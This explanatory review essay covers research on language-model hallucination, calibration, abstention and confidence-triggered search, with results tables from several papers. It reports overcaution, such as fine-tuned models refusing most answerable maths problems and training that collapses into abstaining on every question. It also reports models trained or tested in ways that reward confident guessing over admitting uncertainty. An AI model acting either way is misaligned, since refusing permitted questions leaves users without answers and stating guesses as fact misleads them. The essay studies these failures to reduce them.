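A model could get every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues use this case in their 2026 paper to argue that good calibration is not enough. They think that in many applications it is better to withhold such answers than to show them, particularly when users disregard low-confidence warnings.

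Experiments by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues suggest that such users are common. A hedge can also get lost before it reaches the reader. Someone might paste an answer into a report and leave out "about 60% sure", or a program might save a date in a database that has no column for confidence. How much this matters depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator.

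Two readers might use the exact model's answers to the same hundred questions, each getting 1 point for a right answer. The first checks every answer, so wrong ones lose no points. The second ignores the confidence labels and loses 3 points for each wrong answer. If the model answers everything and labels its confidence, the first reader gets 64 points and the second gets −44. If it answers only the 50 questions on which it has a 90% chance of being right, the first gets 45 and the second gets 30. Abstaining therefore lowers the careful reader's score by 19 points and raises the careless reader's by 74. If a right answer is worth the same to both, abstaining is better overall once more than about a fifth of readers are careless.

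### Why tests teach models to guess

Models still guess often, and Kalai and colleagues trace this to how developers train and test them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a person with a single published obituary, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from others. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a calibrated model with only this first stage of training must get at least roughly that share of questions wrong. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

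Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" to these questions. But developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, abstaining is never the best choice, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks score this way. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems, gives a wrong patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score. The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate replies to real user requests out of 10. A model following its instructions could well give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with factual errors 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that separate hallucination tests can do much to reduce hallucination while the best-known benchmarks reward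 guessing.

They illustrate the effect with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

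When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy.

Abstention does throw away some right answers, which is the most common objection to it, but in these figures it prevented many more errors. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% of the questions, but its right answers rose by only 6 percentage points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the added answers were right. Compared with guessing, abstaining lost it about a quarter of its right answers and avoided nearly three quarters of its errors.

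That is a better trade-off than in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where avoiding 80% of the errors meant losing 52% of the right answers. Their simulated model was right 75% of the time, so a withheld answer was more likely to be right. Abstaining loses the fewest right answers when a model knows little. GPT-5-mini probably still answered too often, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

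### Stating the threshold in the question

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exams and formerly in the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also propose telling the model the penalty, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already care about instead of creating more specialised ones.

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and lists the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". Their 2026 version gives credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand than a penalty. Moon (2026) reused their template in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a threshold of 75%, Moon instructs the model to "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and tells it that an abstention counts as 75% correct. At a threshold of zero, Moon instructs the model never to abstain.

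Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer matters because no single penalty suits every use. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. If a benchmark doesn't disclose its penalty, a model tuned for a penalty of 1 will lose to a more cautious model when the penalty is 9 and may beat it when the penalty is 1. The result then depends on a number the models weren't given.

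If the question states the threshold, a single model can be best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right is above the one stated. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Testers can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without the model having to state its confidence as a number. This is an ideal, however, and Moon found that small open models barely respond to the stated threshold.

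### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether their proposal would make a simple safeguard look attractive to developers. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. They ran this check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all of SimpleQA. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

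The scores below are averages per question, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put it off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score | Right when told to guess | Score when told the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 0.43 | 71% | 0.46 |
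| with check | 61% | 9% | 0.52 | 73% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 0.05 | 50% | 0.18 |
| with check | 42% | 14% | 0.28 | 51% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 0.02 | 49% | 0.22 |
| with check | 36% | 15% | 0.21 | 51% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 0.07 | 46% | 0.14 |
| with check | 34% | 20% | 0.14 | 47% | 0.17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the first three models' errors and a third of Claude's, but it also removed some of every model's right answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject it for all four models, but would adopt it for all four if each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1.

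Most of that reversal comes from the penalty itself, because the check raised every score even when the prompt contained nothing about scoring. Telling the model what the penalty was helped separately. The benefit was small for Gemini 3 Pro, but Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without any check. The accuracy gain when models were told to guess is weaker evidence for the proposal, because that condition used a different check, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

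The models scored much worse at higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. With the check and no mention of scoring, the scores inferred from the table at a penalty of 3 are about 0.34 for Gemini 3 Pro, about zero for GPT-5, and below zero for the other two. Newer models may well do better.

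The "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prefer this rule to plain accuracy, but don't think its 50% confidence threshold is right for every use.

### Teaching a model to recognise what it knows

Better tests reward abstaining, but a model must still learn which questions to decline. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for teaching this. It argued that ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to guess, because it trains the model to give the listed answer to every question, including those it knows nothing about.

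R-Tuning first has the model answer every training question once. Questions where its answer matches the listed one go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. Each training example then contains the question, the listed answer, and a follow-up question about whether the model is sure, based on its own knowledge. The example ends with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. After fine-tuning on these examples, the model answers a new question and labels its answer as sure or unsure, and the system withholds the unsure answers.

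One attempt per question is a noisy test of knowledge. If the model gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time, 60% of those examples end in "sure" and the rest in "unsure". A model that learned this pattern perfectly would give "sure" the higher probability whenever its chance of being right was above 50%, so the method has a built-in threshold of about 50%. A variant has the model answer each question ten times and labels the half whose answers vary most as "unsure". It can sort the questions without an answer key, but it labels half of them "unsure" even if the model can answer nearly all of them correctly.

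Zhang and colleagues used R-Tuning to train three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, all now very old. They measured average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. R-Tuning raised it from 52% to 69% for the largest model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on ParaRel the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was under one percentage point. On ParaRel questions from unfamiliar domains, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 75% with R-Tuning and 78% with ordinary fine-tuning.

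### Ranking refusals between right and wrong answers

Hongshen Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used reinforcement learning instead. This is a different paper from SaySelf, whose first author is Tianyang Xu. Its aim is the ranking in OpenAI's guidelines, with a right answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. The method, reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, has three steps:

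1. The model answers each training question several times, and a program compares the answers with the known one. If all are right, the training data marks a right answer as better than a refusal. If only some are right, it marks a right answer as better than a wrong one. If none are right, it marks a refusal as better than a wrong answer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score replies from these comparisons, after first learning from ordinary comparisons of how helpful replies are.
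3. The first model trains with PPO to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

For questions without a known answer, the method samples multiple answers and checks how many agree. It ranks answering above refusing if more than half agree, and below it if fewer than half do. It would therefore favor answering when the model consistently repeats the same mistake.

They trained Llama 2 Chat 7B, a model from 2023. These are the results on TriviaQA, calculated from their published scores:

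| Version | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 58.9% | 38.8% | 2.3% |
| Cautious system prompt | 42.4% | 36.3% | 21.3% |
| Knowledge feedback | 50.1% | 18.1% | 31.8% |

The cautious prompt reduced the model's right answers by 16.5 percentage points and its wrong answers by only 2.5 points, so the model mostly declined questions it would have got right. Knowledge feedback reduced right answers by 8.8 points and wrong answers by 20.7 points. By Chow's rule, knowledge feedback is worthwhile for anyone whose threshold is above about 0.3, and the unprompted model is better below that.

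### Three-way rewards and the collapse into silence

A simpler approach is to reward the model directly for each outcome. Hongshen Xu and colleagues tried this for comparison, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. On arithmetic questions, the resulting model got 28% right and 32% wrong, while the model trained with knowledge feedback got 32% right and 12% wrong.

TruthRL, a later method, uses a three-way reward. Terven and colleagues report that its main experiments keep the three reward values fixed and use a language model to judge answers, which avoids penalising correct ones for unexpected wording. Because the values are fixed, the threshold is too. Reinforced hesitation, from Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), varies the penalty for errors so that developers can train models for different stakes.

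Training with any such reward can collapse, leaving a model that abstains on every question. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 3, and the model is right 40% of the time. Answering then earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average, while abstaining earns 0. Early in training, before the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones, every update pushes it towards always abstaining. Once it does, every reply earns 0, and nothing in the reward favours answering again. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which training collapsed in this way.

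The opposite failure is also possible, because a model that never says "I don't know" during training is never rewarded for it. Some supervised examples of abstaining would solve this, but they can cause over-refusal. When Hongshen Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 directly on the preferred replies to arithmetic questions, it refused about 80% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. It got 23% of the rest right, compared with 25% for the original model without a system prompt, so it was refusing more often without getting better at choosing which problems to refuse. Knowledge feedback did better, though the model still got 40% of the problems wrong and only 17% right, and refused the other 43%.

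Moon's experiments with a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, suggest that the mix of training examples matters. At a threshold of 0.9, only 3.3% of the training questions called for an answer, and the trained model abstained on all 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained the same way, 29% of the questions called for an answer, and at 0.75 that model scored better than it would have by always abstaining. OLMo's tendency to abstain also depended on the wording of the prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 93%.

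### Questions that have no answer

When a question has no answer because it rests on a false premise or leaves out necessary information, declining is correct whatever the stakes. If the answer exists but the model lacks it, whether to decline depends on the threshold. A more knowledgeable model should decline fewer of these questions, but just as many of the unanswerable ones.

AbstentionBench, from Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), tests the first kind, using questions with problems such as missing information or false premises. A high score shows that a model can notice a defective question, but it is not evidence that the model will decline to give a birthday it is unsure of, because the wording of a birthday question doesn't reveal whether the model knows the answer. SimpleQA with penalties tests the second kind.

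R-Tuning's best-looking results by far are on three sets of unanswerable questions. Zhang and colleagues' models refused 87% to 99% of them, while models with ordinary fine-tuning refused 1% to 35%, even though their prompts allowed refusal. Every question in those sets calls for a refusal, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. On ordinary questions, where the model has to choose whether to answer, the gains were much less consistent.

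Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will always lack an available answer, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. This means bigger models and web search won't bring accuracy close enough to 100% for guessing to stop mattering. Plain accuracy scoring rewards guessing on such questions, whether or not the model has searched first.

### One threshold for people with different stakes

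One fixed threshold can't suit both a journalist who wants leads, even guesses that are only 30% likely to be right, and a pharmacist checking a dose. Stating the threshold in the prompt would solve this if models followed it, but Moon reports that when Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model and told it the penalty for wrong answers, it responded only weakly. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better, and at high penalties those models beat a threshold applied to the model's confidence from outside. A developer could offer a few such models, from bold to cautious, but would have to train and run each one.

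Long replies need more options than answering or declining. If two of the thirty claims in a biography are doubtful, the model shouldn't refuse to write it. It can leave those claims out or ask the user for more context. Kalai and colleagues count both as ways of signalling uncertainty, but their scoring covers neither, because it includes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and treats all errors as equally bad.

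They also concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something. The operator of a particular service, such as a hospital or a quiz site, can set one in the system prompt because it knows roughly how serious an error would be for its users. For a general chatbot, the developer has to pick a default, and users who prefer a guess can still ask for one.

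## The case for searching when confidence is low

Someone who asks what PGGB stands for wants the name. A web search would probably supply it, but a hedged guess or "I don't know" doesn't. On this view, a system should check its confidence before it replies and look further when that confidence is low.

Searching also does less harm than abstaining when a model's doubt is misplaced. If the model would have got the question right, abstaining deprives the reader of the answer, while searching usually only delays it. A system that searches can therefore reasonably doubt itself more often than one that abstains.

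### Evidence and candidate answers

A system can search for evidence outside the model by retrieving documents from a collection or browsing the web. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A system can also search among candidate answers by sampling the model again, checking its output, or restarting the task.

Sampling more answers helps when the model can find the right answer but doesn't do so every time, such as when it makes a slip in a long calculation. It rarely helps when the model never learned the fact. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and further samples would probably have produced more. Searching can supply the missing fact, but it can also bring in irrelevant or false text.

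Lin and colleagues describe several early systems that use a model's uncertainty to determine when to use a tool. UALA (2024) answers directly if its confidence is above a threshold chosen on a small set of labelled questions, and otherwise starts using tools. FLARE (2023) drafts one sentence at a time. If the probability of any token in the draft is too low, it builds a search query from the draft and writes the sentence again.

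### When a search pays

A search is worthwhile if its expected gain over the better of answering and abstaining is greater than its cost. On the scale where a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), answering with probability p of being right is worth (p − t)/(1 − t). Call the probability after the search q. The model can still abstain at that point, so it should search when

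average of max(0, (q − t)/(1 − t)) − cost of search > max(0, (p − t)/(1 − t))

At t = 0.75, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly should abstain and score 0 if it can't search. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of finding a page that raises the model's chance of being right to 95%, and the model abstains if the search fails. Searching then adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should search if doing so deducts less than that from its score. If the model starts at 90%, answering without a search already scores 0.6 points on average. The same page would raise this to 0.8, so searching adds only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points. If the question asks for a birthday that nobody ever published, searching adds nothing, however unsure the model is.

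*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a simpler rule without abstention. Each search multiplies the reward for a right answer by a discount γ, so the model should search when γ times its chance of being right after searching is at least its chance of being right without searching. If γ is 0.8 and retrieval leads to a right answer 75% of the time, the model should search whenever its confidence is 60% or lower.

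Comparing the model's confidence in its own answer with its chance of success after retrieval requires calibrated confidence. On PopQA, recalibration with labelled questions reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence from 0.618 to 0.029. The recalibrated confidence was then included in the model's prompt. However, the estimated chance of success after retrieval is the same for every question, so it can't identify the questions on which retrieval is hopeless.

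They apply similar reasoning to candidate answers. Suppose exactly one of three candidates is right, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each check reveals for certain whether a candidate is right, but multiplies the final reward by γ = 0.8. Choosing the first candidate without checking gives an average reward of 0.60, while checking it first gives about 0.74. The best policy is to check the most likely remaining candidate until one has a probability above γ. Real checks are less reliable, especially when the same model does the checking.

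### Retrieving when a trained model is unsure

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfRAG*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to recognise when it should retrieve. Before this training, the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to when to retrieve. On CRAG, a set of factual and reasoning questions, it was right only 33% of the time when it stated 80% confidence.

The training used 3,000 questions about single facts, such as who directed a film, from DBpedia, a public database. The model answered each question, and a larger Llama model compared the answer with the database. If the answer was right, the training label was the correct answer, and if it was wrong, the label was "I am unsure about the answer". Every prompt also included the instruction "Answer only if you are confident". These are the results before any retrieval:

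| Question set | Right before training | Wrong before | Right after training | Wrong after | Unsure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0% | 26.0% | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% | 35.9% | 4.9% | 2.1% | 93.1% |
| CRAG | 58.7% | 25.7% | 39.4% | 4.4% | 56.2% |

Judged only on abstaining, this model is very cautious, because it gives up three quarters of its right answers on SimpleQA. Much of this caution depends on the instruction. When the researchers left it out at test time, the trained model got 17.3% of SimpleQA questions right and 26.8% wrong. The training labels also mattered. When the researchers labelled every training question with the correct answer, including those the model had got wrong, 68.4% of its SimpleQA answers were wrong. This fits R-Tuning's argument that ordinary fine-tuning teaches models to guess.

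ConfRAG sends the "unsure" questions to retrieval, so most of the lost answers come back. Huang and colleagues tested it with a web search service and a database of facts:

| System | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | Median time | CRAG right | CRAG wrong | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model alone | 20.0% | 35.9% | 0.48 s | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.48 s |
| Always retrieve | 78.1% | 10.5% | 1.90 s | 61.1% | 23.8% | 1.90 s |
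| ConfRAG | 77.2% | 11.5% | 1.80 s | 62.3% | 23.5% | 1.28 s |

ConfRAG was about as accurate as retrieving every time, and it cut median waiting time by a third on CRAG but by only a twentieth on SimpleQA. The share of retrievals it saves is less clear. Huang and colleagues report over 30% in one place and 5–19% in another, while the "unsure" rates in the first table imply that the model skipped retrieval on 7% of SimpleQA questions and 44% of CRAG questions.

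To avoid delay, the system starts retrieval while the model is still answering and stops it if the model's confidence is high. It may therefore reduce delay more than it reduces search fees. The system always uses retrieval for questions about changing facts, such as a share price, whatever the model's confidence.

### A signal during reasoning

In ConfRAG, the decision to search comes only after the model has given a complete answer. But one doubtful fact near the start of a longer piece of reasoning can spoil everything after it, so it may be better to search as soon as the doubt arises. Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence at the end, and also trained one to write "uncertain" whenever its current reasoning step seemed unreliable.

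The training used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Replies with more than two markers received a further penalty. If the model has probability p of being right, omitting the marker earns 7p − 2 on average and using it earns 3.5p. Using the marker therefore earns more when p is below about 57%, so the reward has a built-in threshold, much as R-Tuning does.

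A probe that reads the model's internal activations around the first marker makes the final decision about whether to retrieve. Before training, the marker and probe together sent 128 of 848 wrong answers to retrieval, or 15.1%. After training, they sent 576 of 653, or 88.2%. The number of wrong answers that did not trigger retrieval fell from 720 to 77. Of the answers that did trigger it, 83.2% were wrong, up from 53.5% before training.

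The marker's own contribution may be smaller than 88.2% suggests. Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, and accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of the accuracy gain probably came from formatting, because the share of replies with a proper answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%.

Guo and colleagues then tested retrieval on 500 questions from each of five datasets. Answers exactly matched the listed answer 25.9% of the time with no retrieval, 28.4% with retrieval on every question, and 40.9% with the marker, which triggered retrieval on 61.4% of questions. Their model trained to state confidence at the end did slightly better, at 41.6%, and retrieved on only 48.1% of questions. Both trained models also answered better than the original model when none of them used retrieval, so better timing of searches explains only part of the gain.

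### Retrying after a long search

Answering a single question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, can require many searches and page visits. A model that does this and chooses its own next step is called an agent. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2026) had web agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 at the end of each attempt, and used that number to decide whether the agent should try again.

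The agents were badly overconfident. When the better of the two models stated 90–94% confidence, it was right only 53% of the time. But stated confidence can still be used to decide when to retry, because that only requires more confident answers to be right more often. Accuracy was close to zero below 70% confidence and more than twice the average at 95% or above.

Ou and colleagues took the lowest threshold above which accuracy on a separate set of questions was a chosen percentage better than average. The agent stops as soon as its confidence reaches that threshold. After ten attempts without success, it returns the answer in which it had the most confidence. In one version, each attempt starts from scratch. In another, the agent gets a summary of the previous attempt, and in a third, it sees its earlier low-confidence answers and must find a different one. These are the results on BrowseComp:

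| Method | gpt-oss-120b right | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% | 3.76 | 41.3% | 5.67 |
| Retry with a summary | 48.7% | 3.31 | 40.1% | 5.55 |
| Retry with earlier answers excluded | 54.5% | 3.87 | 41.8% | 5.72 |

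Retrying matched or beat the weighted vote in most cases with 43% to 67% fewer attempts, though it still took three to six times as many attempts as answering once. Excluding earlier answers did not always help. On the Chinese version of the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 54.3% with earlier answers excluded, compared with 59.2% when starting from scratch and 59.9% with either vote. One likely reason is that a low-confidence answer is sometimes right, and excluding it forces the agent to replace it.

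The agents also missed many right answers that they had found or could have found. When Ou and colleagues ran ten attempts on every question, at least one attempt was right for 70.3% of questions with gpt-oss-120b and 68.6% with DeepSeek-V3.1. Better confidence estimates could in principle recover much of the difference between these figures and the agents' actual accuracy, without better searching.

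### Confidence in the answer and in the search

Low confidence in an answer doesn't mean that a search will help. A model may be 20% sure of someone's birthday, but no search can find the date if it was never published. The model may also be 80% sure of a dose that it could quickly check. Lin and colleagues therefore distinguish confidence that a tool call is warranted from confidence in the final answer. Confidence in tool calls is calibrated if 70% of the calls made at 70% confidence are warranted.

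An agent might underrate what it knows, and so search too readily, and then overrate what it finds. The errors also have different consequences, since an unnecessary search mostly wastes time and money while an unnecessary guess can mislead someone. Lin and colleagues conclude that each decision needs its own calibration and threshold.

A July 2026 measurement supports the distinction. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that low stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.63 for predicting when retrieval would improve an answer. That is better than chance, but a system relying on stated confidence will often search without benefit and skip searches that would have helped.

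*Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable* (2026) trains an agent more directly on the benefit of searching. It scores each search using how uncertain the agent is without the evidence, how uncertain it is with the evidence, and the difference between the two. When the trained agent was fairly sure without evidence, it searched less often than an earlier agent, HiPRAG. Both agents searched often when they were unsure. Overall, the trained agent searched less on questions that need one fact and more on those that need several.

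### Evidence that misleads

Retrieved text can make a right answer wrong. In Guo and colleagues' tests, retrieving on every question raised accuracy on the three datasets whose questions require combining several facts, but lowered it from 29.2% to 25.4% on Natural Questions and from 54.8% to 43.0% on TriviaQA. The model could already answer many of those questions without retrieval, and the extra passages seem to have interfered. In forecasting, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped on economic and sports questions but was often useless or harmful on politics, science and technology.

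Search can also make a model more confident in its mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools it could use when prompted, and with tools it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. They looked at the questions that all three versions got wrong, so a change in confidence could not come from a change in which questions were wrong. Average confidence in those wrong answers was:

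| Task and tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Training the model to search raised its accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, so searching was clearly useful. But the answers that remained wrong looked even more certain than before. Running code had the opposite effect, probably because a program that fails or prints an absurd result is a plain sign of trouble, while a page about the wrong person still reads well. (Lin and colleagues credit Xuan and colleagues with the distinction between call confidence and answer confidence, but this experiment compares types of tool and measures only confidence in answers.)

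Xuan and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing the reward. RLCR gives 0 points both to a right answer with 0% confidence and to a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Their version leaves a gap of at least one point between right and wrong answers. With stated confidence c, the rewards are

right answer: 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − c)²]

wrong answer: −β₂ × c²

where β₁ and β₂ are positive weights. For a given answer, honest confidence is still the best report if the two weights are equal. With this kind of training, ECE fell by up to 68% relative to the methods they compared it with.

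Token confidence has a similar problem. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) examined agents that search over several turns and found that a score based on token probabilities stayed at 87% of its peak even on questions where every attempt was wrong. Confidence was inflated for words that the agent copied from a page, because copied words are easy to predict whether or not the page answers the question.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how doubt can also disappear earlier in the process, when an agent turns an uncertain decision into a search query that doesn't record the uncertainty. Suppose an agent isn't sure which of two actors a question refers to and searches for one of them. All the results will be about that actor, so the final answer may look well supported even though the choice of actor was a guess.

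Searching when in doubt is especially risky when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer (for example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?"). With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they correctly abstained on only 47.7% of the unanswerable half, down from 54.7%. The average cost per correct response, counting tokens and search calls, doubled.

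For one model, o4-mini, accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while abstention kept getting worse as the search limit rose to 19. Models abstained more often when the retrieved text contained evidence against an answer, such as a statement that nobody knows it. A search that finds nothing provides no such evidence, and the agent can't easily tell whether the query was bad or the fact is missing.

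### Errors that survive the evidence

An agent that searches because it doubts its first answer still has that answer in its context. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested whether this stops the agent from accepting a correction. They collected wrong answers that four open models gave to difficult web questions when given no evidence. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation and supplied passages containing the right one, with searching turned off.

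Three of the four models, Qwen3.5, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b, repeated a confidently stated wrong answer from earlier in the conversation in at most 3% of cases. The fourth, a small Nemotron model, got 73.2% of questions right when its earlier answer was left out and 57.2% when the conversation included it as "The answer is...". Its accuracy fell to 40.3% when a user insisted that the wrong answer was correct. The same insistence lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

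Nemotron repeated the mistake in 27.5% of cases when the earlier answer was worded confidently, but in only 7.5% when it was worded "My best guess is..., but I'm not sure". Expressing doubt may therefore make a later search more effective, at least for models that tend to repeat their first answer. This is a reason to combine hedging with searching.

With search turned on, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron often failed before they reached the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results, but the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of answer pages among the results by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, a difference that could easily be chance.

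Putting the decisive passage into the prompt worked much better. It raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with an irrelevant passage. These tests used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the exact gains are uncertain.

### Searches that end without an answer

In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing, even though the passage was in the prompt. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. It could usually use the evidence it had, but it lacked a good rule for stopping. A hedged answer, or at least a clear "I don't know", would have been more useful to the user than no answer.

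A search that works as intended can also return too little information to answer the question. With real retrieval, ConfRAG still left 11.4% of SimpleQA questions unanswered and got 11.5% wrong. After such a search, the system has to decide again whether to answer, abstain or search further, now with a different probability of being right.

BrowseConf leaves out this last step. In the 2025 preprint, Ou and colleagues prompted the agent to assume that every question has an answer and never to reply that it couldn't find one. After ten unconvincing attempts, the agent must still return its most confident answer, even if its stated confidence is below 70%, a level at which answers are almost always wrong. If a wrong answer is penalized by 1 point, such an answer loses nearly a full point on average, while abstaining loses nothing.

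Adding abstention would be simple, but the confidence threshold has to be set using answers given after searching. Xuan and colleagues' results suggest that a threshold set using answers from memory would lead to accepting too many wrong answers, because searching raises a model's confidence in its mistakes.

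## The case for measuring uncertainty outside the model's words

Stating confidence, abstaining and searching all depend on an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Most of the systems described so far take that estimate from the model's own text, but a model's statement about its answer is also an output and can be as wrong as the answer. Some researchers therefore argue for estimating uncertainty with a separate measure and using a separate rule to decide what the user sees.

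### Reasons to distrust the stated number

*Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* describes stated confidence as testimony rather than measurement. It proposes judging that testimony better, for instance by checking whether the model gives reasons and backs down when evidence undermines them. Those who favour outside measures would instead measure the model's uncertainty without relying on what it says.

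Training and prompting can also change how a model talks about its confidence without changing what it knows. MetaFaith changed models' hedging with a system prompt that contained no new facts. Training for a pleasing tone could make models hedge less, since Zhou and colleagues found a bias against uncertain wording in human preference data. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the training data, not the confidence of the trained models.

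In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice tests. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

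Developers can test, adjust or replace an outside uncertainty score without retraining the model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical use partly for this practical reason.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed their measure to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The method has three steps:

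1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in most of the experiments), with some randomness.
2. A language model puts answers that imply each other, given the question, into one group.
3. The share of answers in each group, p, goes into the formula entropy = −Σ p × ln(p).

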